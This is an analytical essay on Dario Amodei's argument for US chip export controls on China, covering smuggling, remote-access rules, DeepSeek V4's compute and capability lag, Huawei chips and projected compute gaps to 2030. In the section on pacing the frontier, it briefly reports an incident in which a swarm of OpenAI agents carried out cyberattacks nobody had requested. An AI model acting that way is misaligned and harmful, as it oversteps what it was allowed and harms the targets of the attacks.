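Amodei's case depends heavily on timing. When ChinaTalk raised Nvidia's argument that export controls create customers for Huawei, he said it was probably correct over 10 to 15 years but considered that almost irrelevant, because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* likewise says a blockade might have made sense if AI far beyond human ability were just a few years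 away. So Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang could agree about what the controls do for Huawei and still want opposite policies.

Amodei's forecast has since moved slightly later. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he expected AI of this kind if the scaling laws held for another year or two, which would put it in 2027 or 2028.

The two scenarios also leave out the possibility that China could steal the first such models, as the LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* objected. The post acknowledged that China might then lack the chips to run enough copies to compete, so the controls would still have some effect.

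### Objections to the essay

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so a shortage of chips in China would hold back a rival. Amodei himself told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek might now belong with the handful of companies able to train leading models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was by then winning the AI race and preparing to go public. This conflict of interest is a good reason to distrust the figures that only Anthropic can check, especially the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its lead over V3 in the company's internal tests. It matters less for the argument about delay, which depends on the dates of the rules and of DeepSeek's purchases.

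Amodei also called R1 much less interesting than V3 and didn't mention R1-Zero, the version that learned to reason without human examples. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought R1-Zero was arguably DeepSeek's most important result, and wondered whether the big American laboratories already knew the method or Amodei was playing it down. Amodei described R1 as a replication of OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek had done more than that if the method was new to the American laboratories.

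The deepest objection is to the goal itself. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, Amodei offers a choice between an all-powerful American AI and an all-powerful Chinese one. Bauschard (2026) adds in *The Race to What?* that the race could start the conflict it is supposed to prevent. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to gain a permanent advantage, it might attack Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while it still could. Amodei's January essay does not answer this objection, and the more decisive he says the lead will be, the more reason China has to act early.

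### Slowing China in order to slow down

Amodei did answer a related worry, that racing leaves no time for safety. He told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China were level, neither could slow down for safety without falling behind. If the United States were two years ahead, it could use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be ahead. It could extend its lead by speeding up, but that would leave less time for safety, while holding China back would not.

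By late 2026 this had become central to his case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that AI was helping to build its successors and that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments try to reach an understanding with China.

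But as Bauschard reports the argument, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Amodei therefore also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he described the policy as pursuing coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

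The American lead was not very large. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, described it as "at least several months" and set a goal of 12 to 24 months. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of several months is too short to allow that much delay, so on his own argument the controls have to widen the lead before American companies can slow down as much as he would like.

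Anthropic had also changed its explanation of how Chinese laboratories kept up. In January 2025, Amodei pointed to DeepSeek's chips and took no position on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). In *2028*, the company called the controls "incredibly successful" and said Chinese laboratories stayed close through talent, loopholes and large-scale distillation. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that by July the company was warning that these laboratories were rapidly closing the gap by distillation. If a laboratory can stay within months of the frontier partly by copying, chips affect the quality of its models less than the 2025 essay suggested, though they still limit how many people it can serve.

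China's commerce ministry responded to the pacing plan by calling the September essay further proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony, and a Chinese technology commentator complained that Amodei was asking for cooperation while trying to slow China down. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal, giving up throttling in exchange for pacing. But a threat only helps in a negotiation if the other side can get it lifted, and Amodei wants the chip controls to stay in place while the two countries talk.

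## Do the controls keep chips out, and does the shortage slow DeepSeek?

Amodei expected that China would be unable to get millions of chips and that the shortage would increasingly hold back its models. Nobody could check either prediction in January 2025. By December 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence on both, though much of it came from anonymous sources or firms that sell their data.

### What Chinese companies could get legally

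The US government changed its policy on Nvidia's sales to China several times after R1. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence, and in July it said it would grant licences. In January 2026 it opened the way to sales of the much faster H200. For a while after that, the Chinese government was the main obstacle to a huge number of good chips entering China, with about 600,000 H200s left in Hong Kong waiting for its approval. Together, those chips have roughly 25 times the computing speed of everything SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had in January 2025.

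Remote access was an even bigger gap in the controls. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that renting chips abroad would give Chinese companies the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the Beijing company Moonshot AI in developing its Kimi K3 model, according to a report by The Information cited in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

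The Commerce Department tried to close this opening with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies American chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. The limit is low enough that the main stage of V3's training would have taken about five months on 750 H100s, instead of the 54 days it took.

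The market reacted quickly to the rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, for SemiAnalysis) cites a report that Nvidia told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. It adds that data centres there with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. But the rule has a large gap, since Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

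### Smuggled chips

Nanos and colleagues also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by electrical power, have ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is 750,000 to 1 million chips.

Part of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records where its exports are shipped, while China records where its imports were made. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China, so nearly all of it arrives through other countries. Much of this could be legal, because the trade category also covers ordinary servers. But the servers that pass through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, and believe that even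 more chips reach China through the United States.

The prices are strong evidence that the illegal trade is large, but its exact size is much less certain. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its estimates, so outsiders can't check the 1.5-gigawatt figure. The $11 billion figure probably includes some ordinary servers.

Amodei thought smugglers would struggle to hide $10 billion of trade. He was right in the narrow sense that anybody can find this trade in customs data. But his argument also depended on the US government acting once smuggling became that visible, and for a long time it didn't. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau that runs the controls. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.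 The department didn't put the company on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026, after the story had become a scandal.

In February 2026, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model, V4, on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell to China. The official didn't say how the government got this information.

V4 itself can't settle the matter. According to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4 Pro, uses 49 billion parameters for each token and learned from 33 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb as for V3, that took

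6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

or about three times as much as V3. If DeepSeek's chips worked as efficiently as they did for V3, the run needed about 7.9 million GPU-hours. The 10,000 or so H800s that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had could do that in about 33 days. So DeepSeek could have trained V4 on chips it bought legally, which neither proves nor disproves the official's claim.

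### Is DeepSeek short of chips?

DeepSeek says the shortage slows it down. When it released V4 in April 2026, it told customers that a lack of high-end compute limited how much of V4 Pro it could offer, and that it expected to cut the price once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in bulk later that year. In its paper on V3.2, a model from December 2025, it attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to using less training compute than the leading American laboratories.

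The size of V4's training run fits this account. DeepSeek used three times as much compute for V4 as it had for V3 sixteen months earlier. At the 4.6x a year that CSIS cited for growth in developers' compute, it would have used seven or eight times as much. The comparison leaves out reinforcement learning, where DeepSeek may have increased its spending faster.

The V4 paper also shows that the shortage now constrains inference more than communication between machines. In V3, DeepSeek had limited each token to experts on four machines because the connections between them were slow. It removed that limit in V4 because its engineers had found a way to exchange nearly all of the data while the chips were calculating. They advise chipmakers that, past a certain point, faster links bring diminishing returns. Much of their effort went instead into reducing the calculation and memory that inference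 needs. When handling a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much calculation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much attention memory.

Even so, DeepSeek ran short of capacity. In mid-November 2026, users of its free app and website began to see notices about "insufficient computing power", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power*. Some used up their daily allowance in less than two hours. *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (冀, 2026) reports that the caps did not apply to developers who pay by the token. Demand had risen fast. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November, the most of any model.

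A company that gives away a popular product will run out of chips in any country, so the caps alone are weak evidence about export controls. 冀 cites reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) in October and that investors expected most of it to go on computing. An American company with that much cash could order Nvidia's best chips, though it might have to wait for them. DeepSeek could not, partly because of US export controls and partly because Beijing was also restricting imports. Liang Wenfeng told investors in July that the team knew how to train better models but was held back by a lack of compute. He was raising money for compute at the time, but he had said much the same before.

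The shortage is real, and it clearly limits how many people DeepSeek can serve. It is harder to establish whether the shortage makes DeepSeek's models worse.

### How far behind DeepSeek is

The most careful independent measure of V4 comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model a capability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

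chance of solving the task = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. It then fits the scores to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks and rescales them so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

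In its paper, DeepSeek estimates the lag at three to six months. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different tests. On contest mathematics, V4 scored within a few points of GPT-5.5. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On abstract puzzles that are mostly secret, the scores were 46% and 79%. The private tests deserve more weight because developers can tune a model for public ones, on purpose or by accident. CAISI is part of the government that imposes the controls, but it committed to its set of tests in advance.

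Eight months is about normal. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Amodei had compared V3 with American models that were seven to ten months older. By these figures, the gap hardly changed between V3 and V4, though critics of the controls might have expected it to close and defenders had predicted it would grow.

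Other measures give mixed results. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found only a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of building web pages, which prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a joint assessment by British and American government testers, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found K3 well below the frontier at hacking. A lag in months is also less informative when AI is improving faster, because eight months brought more progress in late 2026 than in 2024.

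### Blocked copying and missing chips

Chinese laboratories appeared to be falling behind schedule in late November 2026, partly because of chips and partly because American companies had begun to block distillation much more effectively. Reuters' sources, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), said that Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had missed its November target for its GLM-5.5 model partly because of the block on distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) adds an internal estimate by DeepSeek's researchers, without giving a source for it.

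| Company | Delay | Reported cause | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 misses its November release | Blocked distillation, in part | Yes |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 slips from year-end into 2027 | The November rule on remote access | Not yet |
| Moonshot | Time between major models grows from six months to twelve or more | Loss of all compute abroad | Only if access ends entirely |
| DeepSeek | Lag grows from 3–6 months to 9 | Loss of all distillation | Only if access ends entirely |

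The rule on remote access was a week old when Reuters published its story, so it can't have caused Z.AI to miss its November target. The one delay in the table that has already happened comes at least partly from blocked copying. The effects that the sources blame on the new rule are all forecasts. The forecast for Moonshot is believable, since a company that rents most of its chips abroad will slow down if it loses them. But Chinese companies and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate the damage while Washington decides how strictly to enforce the rule.

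Laboratories can also find other models to copy. Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta now that OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), separates what Chinese laboratories can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they take from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled answers. A gap of seven or eight months reflects both. If distillation has been hiding part of the effect of the chip shortage, blocking it should widen the gap even if China's chip supply stays the same. A wider gap would be good evidence for the controls' defenders, but the blocking is too recent for anyone to have seen this effect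 yet.

### Can Huawei fill the gap?

If Huawei could replace Nvidia in China, the controls would lose most of their effect. Accounts conflict on how much DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for V4. Some report that it used them only for inference, others that it used them for part of the training. Later accounts mention experiments with post-training, the training stages after the main one.

The evidence that DeepSeek uses Huawei's Ascend chips is strongest for inference. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that overlaps calculation with data exchange. DeepSeek tested the software on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, and it sped up ordinary inference by 1.5 to 1.73 times. DeepSeek also tied its price cuts for V4 Pro to the arrival of Ascend 950s, which makes sense only if it meant to run the model on them.

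The other accounts are less certain, but they can be consistent with this one. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, so DeepSeek could do much of its post-training on Huawei's Ascend chips and the main stage of training on Nvidia's. The main stage is much harder to move to Ascend, because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks and a fault in one can stop them all. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run and gone back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has published nothing showing that it did the main training of V4 on Ascend chips.

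DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Ascend 950s in 2027, which would be a real test of Huawei's chips. A 950 has about half the 8-bit computing speed of an H100, according to Huawei's published specification. If V5 takes three times as much compute as V4, and the 950s run as close to their top speed as DeepSeek's H800s did for V3, DeepSeek would need about 22,000 of them for three months. The second assumption is generous, given what happened in 2025, but China's best-known AI company may be able to get even twice that number.

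A successful V5 would show that a Chinese company can train a strong model without Nvidia chips. China could still lack enough chips for everything else, because Huawei has many other customers to supply and its production capacity is a small fraction of Nvidia's.

### The compute gap to 2030

Rhodium Group compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. A gap of 6x means the American total is six times as large. The comparison is between countries, so it doesn't measure DeepSeek's disadvantage against any one American laboratory. Estimates of today's gap vary. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one.

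In Rhodium's first scenario, Washington makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through the big American cloud providers. In the second, it enforces the limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which widens the gap in 2027 from 6x to 12x. After 2027, the result depends mostly on how many chips China can make.

| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
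|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

If enforcement doubles the gap and the American total stays the same, Chinese firms lose half their compute. Rhodium is therefore assuming that, without that enforcement, about half of their compute in 2027 would come from rented, smuggled and licensed American chips. That share is high for a country under export controls since 2022, so the effects of the controls so far are a poor guide to what strict controls would do.

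In the table, strict enforcement gives the United States a much larger lead in 2027 than deals do, even if controls push China to build its own chip industry, as some argue. If Chinese chipmaking grows quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under deals, the gap in 2030 is 5x under both policies. If it grows at the same rate under both, strict enforcement leaves a wider gap in 2030 too. These results depend on Rhodium's assumptions about how fast China can expand, and on the United States enforcing the rules. Rhodium thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely.

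How much time would a larger gap buy? At the yearly rates CSIS cited, 3x for better methods and 4.6x for added compute, progress is like having 14 times as much compute each year. If Chinese laboratories know the same methods and put the same share of their chips into their best model, then

lag in months = 12 × ln(compute gap) ÷ ln(14)

A 6x gap in compute gives a lag of about eight months, close to what CAISI measured for V4. A 12x gap gives about eleven months, and a 17x gap about thirteen. The match with CAISI is partly luck, because distillation shortens the real lag and progress has sped up since those estimates. But under the formula, large differences in compute become fairly small differences in time. Doubling the gap adds only about three months, so even strict enforcement would barely reach the low end of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. The extra compute would matter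 more for what the United States could do with its models, because a country with 12 times the chips can run far more copies of them.
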